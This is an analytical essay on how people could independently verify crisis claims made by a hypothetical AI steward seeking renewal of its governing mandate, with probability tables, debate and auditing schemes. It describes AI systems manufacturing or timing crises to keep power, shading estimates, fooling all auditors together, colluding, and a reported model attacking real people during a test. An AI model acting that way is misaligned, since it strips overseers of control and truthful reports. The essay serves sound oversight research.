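# Independent verification of crisis claims made by an AI governing system

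## What an AI steward's crisis claim is, and what independent verification would require

Some proposals for governing a world with very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give one such system, the steward, a limited and temporary share in government. The steward would be far more capable than any person or institution. Its powers, called its mandate, would have written limits and would lapse on a set date unless people renewed them. A crisis claim is the steward's statement that a grave danger exists or persists, given as a reason to keep or widen those powers.

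Human governments also make crisis claims, which parliaments, courts and reporters can test. An AI steward's claims would be harder to test, because the steward would see more of the world than its examiners do and would supply much of their information. In independent verification, a verifier (a person, an institution, an instrument or another AI) checks the claim without relying on the steward's word. People disagree about whether any verifier could stay independent of such a capable system.

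Whether to hand power to AI became a public dispute in late 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems, and that leaders of rival companies had begun to attack this view. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

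### Two descriptions of the job

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Eric Neyman, 2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose only task is to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government protects people from violence and theft, guards its monopoly of force and does little else. Neyman assumes that engineers have learned to align AI, meaning to give it the aims they intend, but that the world is still dangerous. If many people have powerful AI, small groups could commit bioterrorism. If only a few have it, a country that is falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive lead.

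The watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, leave ordinary murders to national police, and prevent or audit any rival superintelligence. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agreed on at the start. Changing its duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers, and Neyman thinks this should be difficult.

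Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines, but does not recommend, a more general arrangement called bounded superintelligent authority. It has five conditions. An artificial system fills a defined role and is substantially more capable than every human institution across most of the work of government. A constitution confines it to a stated domain, such as monitoring risks to human survival or checking that states keep to a treaty. National, regional and local bodies keep all the authority they have not explicitly delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role. The whole arrangement needs periodic reauthorisation. Rost assumes that the system at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, since otherwise no constitution would help.

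Both designs stop short of handover, which Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes as humanity ceding control of its future to AI. The essayist Scott Alexander would accept handover if people had satisfied themselves that the system was fully aligned.

The designs differ in what happens to the steward's powers if the verifier reaches no verdict in time. Under Rost's condition of reauthorisation, the mandate ends unless somebody approves its renewal. Neyman sets no end date, so the watchman stays in power. His consensus rule also lets a single major power block retirement if a crisis claim frightens it.

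### Why the end of a mandate is the dangerous moment

When an AI steward claims a crisis halfway through its term but requests no new powers, the claim changes little, because the steward would keep the same powers anyway and people can wait to see whether the danger appears. In the last weeks of the term, the same claim can determine whether the steward continues to govern.

A legislature that renews the steward's mandate when it should have ended gets another term under the steward and can, in theory, correct the mistake at the next vote, but if it lets the mandate lapse during a real emergency, people may die within days. A cautious legislature will therefore lean towards renewal, and will do so again when the next term runs out. Rost cites the constitutional scholars Ferejohn and Pasquino on a similar weakness in emergency rule among humans: constitutions delegate broad powers in the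 expectation of a return to normal, but their mechanisms for ensuring that return are weaker than those for delegating the powers.

Claims for *wider* powers can come at any time. Rost describes how a pandemic, a financial collapse or a military threat would create pressure for the steward to act beyond its mandate. Because the steward is so capable, its intervention would probably work, which would make approval after the fact likely.

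A steward that monitors the world more closely than anyone else can choose when to disclose a danger. It could withhold news of a real danger for months and announce it in the final week. The announcement would be true, but nobody would have time to check how large the danger was or what else might be done about it.

A steward might claim a crisis in bad faith, or it might sincerely overrate a danger. An honest steward in a real emergency would also benefit greatly from a check that people trust, because without one people have little reason to believe its claim.

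### Five statements in one

A crisis claim runs together five statements:

1. The danger exists.
2. It is as large as the steward states.
3. The steward did not cause it.
4. The powers that the steward seeks would help.
5. No lesser measure would do.

Each part of a crisis claim needs its own evidence. Suppose that three weeks before its mandate ends, a steward announces an engineered virus and asks for two more years in office, with control over air travel and biological laboratories. A laboratory with a sample can determine whether the virus exists. Establishing how deadly it is takes longer, because epidemiologists must count infections and deaths. Investigators would need records of who ordered the genetic material and who ran the equipment to trace the virus's origin, and the steward may keep those records. The claim that controlling the laboratories would slow the spread is a prediction.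 Reviewers must also compare the request with smaller ones, such as a sixty-day extension confined to the epidemic, or quarantine under the existing health authorities.

If the steward released the virus itself, the laboratory would still truthfully report that the virus exists, and epidemiologists might confirm that it is as deadly as the steward said. The powers might also help, since a system that designed a virus is well placed to stop it. Only an inquiry into the virus's origin would expose the fraud, and a verifier authorized only to check whether the danger exists would never open one. A watchman like Neyman's, which has a duty to prevent bioterrorism, could also get its crisis by not acting on a plot it had detected.

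International law already sets separate conditions for a similar plea, in which a state that has broken an international obligation argues that it acted out of necessity. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the plea fails unless the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It also fails if the state contributed to the situation. "Contributed" suits a steward better than "caused" because it can cover provoking or neglecting a crisis as well as staging one. The articles also require that the act not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. None of the five statements contains this limit, so a steward could make a claim that is true in every part and still ask for too much.

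Doubts about the separate statements accumulate. A verifier who is 90% sure of each of the five statements, given that the ones before it hold, should be only 59% sure of the whole claim.

### How outsiders could learn of a crisis

How much of this anyone can check depends on the kind of crisis.

Invasions, missile launches and earthquakes are visible physical events. Satellites, seismographs and residents detect them independently, so a steward that wanted to fake one would have to corrupt all of these sources. Neyman considers it easy for his watchman to observe one country invading another, and outsiders share much of that advantage. The remaining doubt is mainly about an event's origin, because people who can see an army moving may not be able to see the forged message that prompted it.

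Epidemics, crop diseases and other spreading events are hard to detect at first but become obvious as they spread. In the first days, a handful of samples may be the only evidence, and whoever holds them controls what others know about the event. A few weeks later, hospitals in many countries have patients of their own. A short extension of the mandate can therefore allow verifiers to reach a much better verdict.

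A hidden human plot leaves fewer traces than an invasion. Neyman expects bioterrorism to be a little trickier for the watchman to detect, though in the end not very hard. It would be much harder for everyone else to detect, because most of the evidence would be messages and purchase records that the steward's own surveillance had collected. Foiling a plot also removes evidence, since no attack occurs whether the steward stopped a real plot or invented one. Police can still look for things a real plot needs, such as conspirators they can question and cultures in a freezer.

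The evidence for events inside computer systems is data, and a system with enough access can write data as easily as it reads them. Even human insiders can withhold the truth for a while. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July. Outsiders learned only in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

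Outsiders may have to act on a warning about a flaw in software or encryption before they can judge it, even when nobody is hiding anything from them. By 3 December 2026, three US government bodies and eight technology companies had issued joint statements on advances in cryptography and were urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) told his readers to upgrade but put off his own full assessment until the situation was clearer. That was sensible advice about upgrading encryption, but accepting two more years of rule by a steward would be a much more serious step to take on an unverified warning.

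Forecasts of what would follow if the steward stepped down are the hardest claims to check. Satellite images taken today could not confirm that "Two powers will race to build a rival superintelligence, and one will attack the other." Neyman's case for building the watchman is a forecast of this sort, and a steward could repeat it whenever its mandate came up for renewal. Letting the mandate lapse would test the forecast directly, but would bring about the crisis if the forecast were correct. Verifiers could instead score the steward's earlier forecasts, or have it withdraw from one region for a trial period. Rost's argument suggests that such comparisons would reveal little, because the steward's interventions would change the conditions used to judge it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures themselves.

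An AI steward inventing a crisis would be more likely to get away with claiming a plot, a software flaw or a forecast danger than an invasion, because people can see whether an invasion is happening. A verification scheme that works only for visible events would therefore miss most of the crises a steward would have reason to invent.

### Independence of inputs, judgement and position

"Independent" can mean several things, and a verifier may have one sort of independence while lacking another.

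A verifier has independence of inputs if the steward does not control how the verifier gets its evidence. A panel of virologists studying gene sequences that the steward sent them lacks this independence, however expert and honest they are.

Independence of judgement means that the verifier's methods and errors do not come from the same source as the steward's. Suppose engineers train an auditing AI on the steward's outputs but give it separate cameras and laboratories. The auditor would collect its own evidence, but it might still misread that evidence in the same way the steward does.

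Independence of position means that the steward cannot appoint, fund, reward or remove the verifier. A health agency with its own samples and scientists lacks this independence if the steward draws up its budget. Rewards are hard to rule out, because a steward that runs much of the economy could do favours for an auditor's employer, home town or sick relative without changing the auditor's salary.

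Legislative oversight of central banks shows a fair measure of all three. As Rost describes it, legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, staff economists help them weigh the bankers' testimony, and the appointments process lets them replace the leadership. The bank does not choose the legislators. A weakness in one area need not spread to the others, so a bank may be opaque about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee. Rost expects this separation to break down when the overseen party is a superintelligence.

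### What three confirmations are worth

All three kinds of independence guard against common-cause failure, in which a single cause misleads or disables several checks at once.

We count a crisis as real only if all five statements hold, and we assume a 5% chance of one at the end of any given mandate. We also assume that the steward always reports a real crisis and, when there is none, reports one anyway 20% of the time. Over 1,000 renewals, it would report 50 real crises and raise 190 false alarms in the other 950 cases. Only 50 of its 240 alarms would be genuine, so without other evidence, a reported crisis has about a 21% chance of being real. The 20% is a guess about the steward's honesty and accuracy. If the approaching deadline raised that figure to 60%, the chance that a reported crisis was real would fall to about 8%.

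Three auditors now examine each alarm. In trials, each has confirmed real crises 95% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. One auditor's confirmation is therefore 9.5 times as likely if the crisis is real as if it is false (95 divided by 10). This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly one confirmation supports the claim. The combined strength of three confirmations depends on how the auditors' errors are related.

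| Relation between the auditors' errors | Real crises (of 50) that all three confirm | False alarms (of 190) that all three confirm | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the crisis is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42.9 | 0.19 | 857 | 99.6% |
| They always err together | 47.5 | 19 | 9.5 | 71% |
| The steward can fool all three together 90% of the time | 47.5 | 171 | 1.06 | 22% |

If three auditors make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three ratios of 9.5 combine to about 857. The combined ratio stays at 9.5 if the auditors always err together, because the second and third add no evidence. Three copies of the same AI model reading the same files might come close to always erring together.

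The bottom row covers deliberate deception. The 10% error rate came from trials with honest mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how often inspectors would miss a false crisis that a more capable system had built to pass inspection. If the steward can deceive them nine times in ten, three confirmations raise the probability that the crisis is real by only about one percentage point over the steward's claim alone.

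That row also assumes that the auditors all confirm or all miss a real crisis together. Suppose instead that they make independent mistakes on real crises and the steward fools them only on false ones. All three then confirm 42.9 of the real crises and 171 of the false alarms, so the probability that a crisis they all confirm is real is 20%, slightly *below* the probability based on the steward's claim alone. In about one real crisis in seven, at least one auditor mistakenly dissents, but the auditors hardly ever dissent from a well-made fake, so unanimous confirmation is faint evidence of a fake.

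*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this effect in police line-ups. It assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a badly run line-up each witness chooses the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is bad, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is bad, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The paper cites a rule of ancient Jewish law that required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, to acquit any defendant its judges unanimously condemned.

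Requiring unanimity also means missing some real crises. Auditors with independent errors fail to agree on about one real crisis in seven, and if powers lapse by default, the steward loses its powers during those crises. Accepting two confirmations out of three lets more than 99% of real crises through, but lowers the chance that a crisis claim that passes is true from 99.6% to 90%.

Hiring more auditors does not prevent a common-cause failure, in which the steward fools every auditor at once. If the chance of this is *q*, the auditors will unanimously confirm at least a fraction *q* of false alarms, however many auditors there are, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement cannot exceed 1/*q*. With *q* at 10%, their agreement cannot raise the probability of a real crisis above 72%, even if they never miss a real crisis. With *q* at 1%, the limit is 96%. To reach 99%, the designers of the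 check would need to be sure that the steward could fool all the auditors in no more than about one in 376 false alarms, and they would have to establish that figure for a system more capable than anyone testing it.

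## The view that a steward proven trustworthy needs no outside check

If a steward can fool every auditor at once, hiring more auditors will not help much, and the effort may be better spent on choosing the steward. On this view, people would test the system as hard as they could before giving it power, and afterwards they would believe what it told them, including its claims about crises.

The premise for this view comes from Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Alexander separates two ideas that critics conflate. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Under handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, humans keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by placing aligned AIs in control. Teslo quotes the version Alexander seems to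 favour, which he titled "God". In it, once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they might as well prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

All the checking in that plan happens before anyone prompts the AI. Alexander's godlike AI would have no mandate to renew, so it would not need to claim a crisis, but the plan's reasoning also applies to a steward with a limited term. People who are satisfied that the steward is fully aligned have no obvious reason to doubt it when it reports a plague.

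The pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that a human veto would then do harm, much as an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an honest steward is right about crises 99% of the time and a human panel is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the steward is right about 92% of the time. A panel that overrode the steward would usually be wrong, and in a real emergency people would die as a result.

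### The dilemma

Defenders of this view can argue that later checks are wasted whether or not the steward is aligned. If it is aligned, its word is already good evidence, and a less able verifier can only delay it or wrongly block it. If it is misaligned, then as a superintelligence it will have arranged to pass whatever check people devise.

If a check helps with neither sort of steward, it is useless even when people cannot tell which sort they have. The dilemma fails only if a steward could make wrong crisis claims that a weaker verifier could still catch, and at least four kinds of steward might fit that description.

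An honest steward can still raise a false alarm. Forecasters get little feedback on rare catastrophes, so even a very capable system may misjudge them. Its duties may also require it to claim a crisis on thin evidence. If it counts a missed attack as nine times worse than a false alarm, it should raise the alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 10%, and most of its alarms near that threshold will be false. Those alarms are justified by its own standard, but people who care more about getting their government back may want a higher threshold, and they can only apply one if somebody tells them the probability. An honest steward would hand over its data, so a verifier would have a fair chance of checking its claim.

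A system can be partly misaligned, behaving well across most of its work and badly in one area. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when investigators asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so an examiner who relied on asking would have passed it. The investigators found similar results in models from other developers. All these models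 are much weaker than a steward would be, so the incident is poor evidence that anyone would catch a misaligned steward. But it does show that misalignment can be serious, patchy and visible to outsiders at the same time.

A test before appointment examines the steward's values at that time. Bentham's Bulldog wants those values to change afterwards, as the AI reflects on moral arguments, because locking in twenty-first-century morals would be dangerous. The steward may therefore hold views ten years later that nobody has examined. It may also be a different system, if each version builds the next. If each successor has a 99% chance of being as trustworthy as the version before it, and there is no way to recover from a failure, the chance that trustworthiness survives twenty upgrades is 82%.

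Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that AIs that are aligned and wise enough at the start would work on improving their own alignment, so that early flaws shrink with each generation. The post puts the chance of success after a good start at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers, though it concedes that a good enough start may be very hard to achieve. Testing the first generation cannot settle whether flaws will shrink or accumulate in later ones. The plan also keeps the AIs corrigible, meaning open to correction by some group of humans or an institution that humans run. It therefore supports trusting AIs with a great deal of work, but not dropping human oversight of the result.

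Suppose the law renews the steward's mandate if the chance of a catastrophic attack in the coming year exceeds 10%. The evidence is patchy, and reasonable assumptions give anything from 4% to 15%, with 7% the best single estimate. The steward reports 12% and can defend every assumption behind it, so it has not lied, but it has shaded the estimate toward renewal. Scoring its forecasts would not expose this. About 12 in every 100 such warnings should come true, but a steward that shades only at renewals makes two or three of them in a decade, too few to show whether 12% was accurate. A second team with the same data could work out the range and ask why the steward chose a figure near the top.

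In each of these cases the steward makes little or no effort to defeat the verifier, so a much weaker verifier may still find something. Defenders can fairly answer that the steward's behavior may get worse. A steward that slants its estimates may also slant the data it sends to the second team, and great capability would make this harder to detect. The number of possible stewards between the extremes is unknown, and nobody has shown that it is close to zero, as the dilemma requires.

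### What people could establish beforehand

Defenders can rescue the first half of the dilemma by defining "fully aligned" so strictly that it rules out shading, drift and careless alarms. An aligned steward's word is then good evidence by definition, and their case depends entirely on showing that a given system meets the definition. Teslo doubts that anyone could show this.

Bentham's Bulldog lists what to look for before handing power to an AI. There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes, either from consistently friendly conduct in important situations where it could misbehave, or from interpretability research, which tries to read a model's motives from its internal workings. The AI should be good at moral philosophy, coherent in its preferences, unwilling to lock its values in, and far more intelligent than people. It should have made good decisions at low stakes,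 such as running a company, and then advised humans on high-stakes decisions for a period. Bentham's Bulldog also wants any early handoff to include some legal process by which humans could take power back.

That last condition is hard to reconcile with a single check at the start. People with a legal right to take power back need some basis for deciding when to use it, and if their only basis is the steward's own reports, the right will be of little use.

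Friendly conduct is convincing only if the AI believes that the situation is real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, and another model might behave well because it suspected a test rather than because it was trustworthy. Monitors can read the text in which a model plans its actions, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible appear to be weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. Redwood Research's post explicitly assumes that the first AIs are not scheming and do not act differently because they recognise a test, but an appointing body would need to prove those assumptions most of all.

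Interpretability might avoid the problem, since it does not depend on what the model chooses to show. But a comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that developers grow current AIs instead of constructing them, and that these AIs cannot interpret their own numerical weights any more than people can interpret their own neurons. That could change, and Bentham's Bulldog expects it to. He adds that if a misaligned superintelligence would be able to kill or disempower everyone, continued human survival will eventually prove alignment. This reasoning works for an AI that would want to seize power, but a steward already in office may get everything it wants by having its term renewed. The people it governed would then survive without learning that it was misaligned.

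### A hundred accurate reports

Trust could also come from experience in office. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that laypeople who cannot follow experts' reasoning can choose between them partly by their track records. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day, so an astronomer who keeps getting it right earns belief on matters that laypeople cannot check. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to AI forecasters in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a popular version reported by Mills, proponents of giving AI more authority argue that once statistics show autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

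Crash statistics predict crashes well because next year's driving resembles last year's, and because a car gains nothing by driving safely until some chosen moment. A crisis claim at the end of a mandate does not resemble the steward's routine reports, and the steward could gain by reporting honestly until then and lying about the crisis.

Suppose people think their steward is 80% likely to be honest and accurate, 10% likely to be careless and get one report in twenty wrong, and 10% likely to be strategic, reporting accurately except when its mandate is at stake. It then makes a hundred routine reports on harvests, troop movements and disease, and people confirm every one.

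| Kind of steward | Chance before the reports | Chance that such a steward gets all 100 right | Chance after the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | 80% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Strategic | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

The hundred reports nearly rule out carelessness, but they don't distinguish an honest steward from a strategic one. Both would have produced the same reports, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The probability that the steward is strategic even rises slightly, because nearly ruling out carelessness makes both remaining explanations more likely.

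Now suppose the steward announces a crisis just before its mandate ends. Assume, as before, that a real crisis occurs at 5% of renewals. An honest steward announces only real crises, while a strategic one always announces a crisis. The chance that this crisis is real is then about 32%, even though the steward has a perfect record. Its word alone would justify 95% confidence only if people had initially put the chance that it was strategic at about one in 360 or less. No number of routine reports can provide that assurance, so it would have to come from the tests before appointment.

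A steward that reached the end of a term, reported no crisis and gave up its powers would provide some evidence of its trustworthiness, because the strategic steward in this example never does this. But terms end rarely, only twice a decade if they last five years, and a patient steward might choose not to lie when it expected to win renewal anyway. Developers could stage thousands of mock renewals during testing, though a model that suspects other tests may suspect these too.

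### Whether being right is enough to rule

A separate objection is that even if the steward is right about the crisis, this does not entitle it to stay in power. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are.

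Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) attacks guardianship, the proposal that the wisest should govern. Dahl argues that political choices trade one good against another, and that technical knowledge does not determine how much of one to give up for the other. He also distinguishes relying on experts from letting them make the final decision, as a patient may follow a doctor's advice and still decide whether to have the operation. A steward might know exactly how many deaths two more years of its rule would prevent, but more knowledge of virology would not settle how much self-government those lives are worth.

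Bentham's Bulldog replies that, on several plausible views, the quality of a government's decisions justifies it whether or not it has democratic input, and that electing representatives is already a kind of handoff. The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can remove a representative and do not have to rely on that representative's account of the country when deciding whether to do so.

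Joseph Raz offers a more careful version of the appeal to results. Under his service conception in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is legitimate over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A steward that saved lives in an epidemic could pass that test without an election. In "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz added that getting the right answer on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for oneself, and that the people under the authority must be able to know it is legitimate. Without that knowledge, they would obey the right authority only by luck. This last condition makes Raz's defence of rule by results an argument for verification, because if nobody can assess a steward's crisis claims, its subjects cannot know whether it is governing well.

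Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects the bargain and writes that he does not consent to handing humanity's future to a machine. He also denies that perfect alignment is possible, arguing that every complex mind is a coalition of competing wills and is not fully aligned even with itself. If he is right, no steward could meet the strict definition of alignment, so the first half of the dilemma could never apply.

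Similar arguments appeared in the public dispute of November 2026. Anthropic's Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Mills also reports him saying that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei says society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern and has mixed views on letting it do whole tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports, while Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control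 without changing their products.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the disavowal, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's public record. He complains that company leaders who reject handover have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse than handover is not building superintelligence.

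A crisis claim can involve both sides of Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks. Watching for epidemics is a task, and people could give it to an AI for the same reasons they might let one drive, but deciding that an epidemic justifies two more years of rule is governing. If the steward's report is the only evidence people have about the epidemic, a system they appointed to watch for epidemics is in practice also deciding whether one justifies extending its rule.

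## The view that rival AI systems can check the steward

People who cannot judge a steward's crisis claim themselves could ask other AI systems of similar ability to judge it. This seems to require trusting several systems instead of one. Supporters reply that nobody needs to trust any of them if the systems have reasons to expose each other, or if they present their arguments in a form that a much weaker checker can test.

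### Why rivals might not collude

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers superintelligent systems that only answer questions but might answer deceptively to further their own aims. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, especially if the collusion can survive a defection. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by building many systems with different training and knowledge, assigning some to criticise the others, and using a fresh copy without memories for each question, so that no system can build up trust or be repaid for a favour. Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds limits on which systems can exchange information.

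Superintelligent systems might work out that other such systems exist even if nobody tells them. Drexler replies that they would then also work out that some of the others are critics and competitors, and that joint deception would be risky.

The audit of a steward fits some of these conditions badly because renewals recur, the verdicts are public, and the stakes would be obvious to every auditor. A human commission could restore some secrecy by dividing up the case. It might give one system only gene sequences, to estimate when the virus first appeared, and another only hospital admissions, with nothing to show either system that its answer affected a renewal. The commission would then have to combine the results itself.

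In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) proposes that the most powerful AIs should be separate individuals that compete to earn memory, processing power or access to real-world resources by exposing each other's faults. He models this on markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, in which rivals catch much of each other's cheating. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

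Brin expects some AIs to cheat anyway, and thinks rivalry is impossible if one company or government controls all the competitors. A steward that ran the data centres would have this control, because it would hand out the rewards. Rewarding AIs for exposing faults also encourages false accusations, so somebody still has to decide which ones are true.

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes leaving that decision to the AIs. The protocol keeps several very different superintelligences in sealed "boxes", where they can't communicate with people or each other. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, and the others judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts. A system gains reputation when its verdicts match the majority view of the "consistent group", the largest set of systems that tend to agree. It earns a very large bonus for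 finding a secret message in another's submission, and the sender is terminated. A system leaves its box only if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof.

Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. If four students each make up an answer at random, the chance that they all name the same tyre is one in 64.

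The protocol checks proofs of alignment and would work less well on crisis claims. "Is the crisis real?" has only two answers, so isolated auditors that all wanted AI rule to continue could all say yes without communicating. The commission would learn more by asking for details that are hard to guess, such as the town where an outbreak began. But matching details would be weak evidence if the auditors all relied on information from the steward, which could have falsified it. Negozio also assumes that engineers already know how to build very different superintelligences and keep them contained.

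### A predictor with no stake in the verdict

An AI auditor without goals of its own would have no reason to collude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Current language models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human motives in the process. A Scientist AI would instead treat a written claim as evidence to be explained, considering both whether the claim is true and why the writer might have made it.

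A steward's crisis claim needs this treatment. At the rates assumed earlier, a well-calibrated predictor whose only evidence is the steward's word would put the chance of a real crisis at about 21%, however eloquent the announcement.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out conditions for building a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it should not develop a preference about whether the steward stays in power. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. They should be rare because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

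The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, and the design requires data that nobody has selected to mislead. The design stores most sources as claims somebody made, and treats only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements as facts. A temperature reading would normally count as a measurement, but if it came through the steward's own network, engineers should store it as the steward's report. Otherwise the predictor would treat a forged reading as an observation. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must do, but do not supply a finished algorithm.

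The predictor might also give no answer. In the 2026 design, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it seems too likely to cause harm. It could withhold the answer that a crisis claim is probably false, because people who believed that answer might drop their defences during a real crisis. A renewal law would therefore need to state what happens to the steward's powers if the predictor gives no answer. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

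### A debate about one virus

In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to judge questions that are too hard for them to answer alone. Two AIs argue opposite sides, each trying to persuade a human judge. Each AI tries to lead the debate to the point where its opponent is most clearly wrong, so the judge does not have to follow the whole argument.

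Suppose a steward says that a virus kills 4% of the people it infects, and a rival AI says the figure is below 1%. Their debate could go like this:

1. The steward says that 6,000 people have died and 150,000 have caught the virus.
2. The rival accepts the number of deaths, but says that more than 600,000 people have been infected.
3. The steward says that its estimate comes from blood surveys in twelve cities, and that each survey covered every district.
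4. The rival picks Porto and says that the survey there missed the three districts where the virus spread first.
5. The judge telephones households on the survey's list for those districts and asks whether anyone came to take blood. Whichever AI is wrong about this loses the debate.

The judge settles a question about fatality rates without knowing any epidemiology. If each statement rests on ten others and the argument is four levels deep, the main claim depends on 10,000 basic facts, but the judge checks only one of them. A false main claim must have at least one false statement at every level below it, so a capable rival can lead the judge to a false basic fact. If the main claim is true, the steward can defend whichever statement the rival attacks.

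The debaters must agree on what the final point would decide. An honest steward should not lose because of one bad survey in Porto, since that error would not turn 150,000 infections into 600,000. The steward could instead claim that the fatality rate stays above 3% even if any two of the surveys are worthless, so that the rival would need to discredit at least three.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate with a judge who checks one AI's answer. In their mathematical model, a judge with limited computing time can check answers that come with a short proof, such as a filled-in sudoku. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer using a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe to answer it.

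Perfect play is a demanding assumption. Both AIs must try to win, and the one defending the true claim must be able to find the flaw in the other's case. A long argument may contain an error that neither debater can find. The judge must also decide the last point correctly, which human judges in experiments do not always do.

### What a weak checker can establish

The theory behind debate comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. The verifier is protected because the prover cannot predict the questions.

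Suppose a steward claims to detect an infection that no human laboratory can. A health agency fills twenty tubes with blood, tossing a coin each time to decide whether the blood comes from a suspected patient or from someone outside the affected area. The steward then sorts the tubes into the two groups. If it were guessing, it would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score is strong evidence that the groups differ, even though the agency cannot see the difference. Diet or local water might explain the difference, so the agency would still have to find out whether a virus causes it. The test fails if the steward can see the coin tosses or recognise the donors from their medical records.

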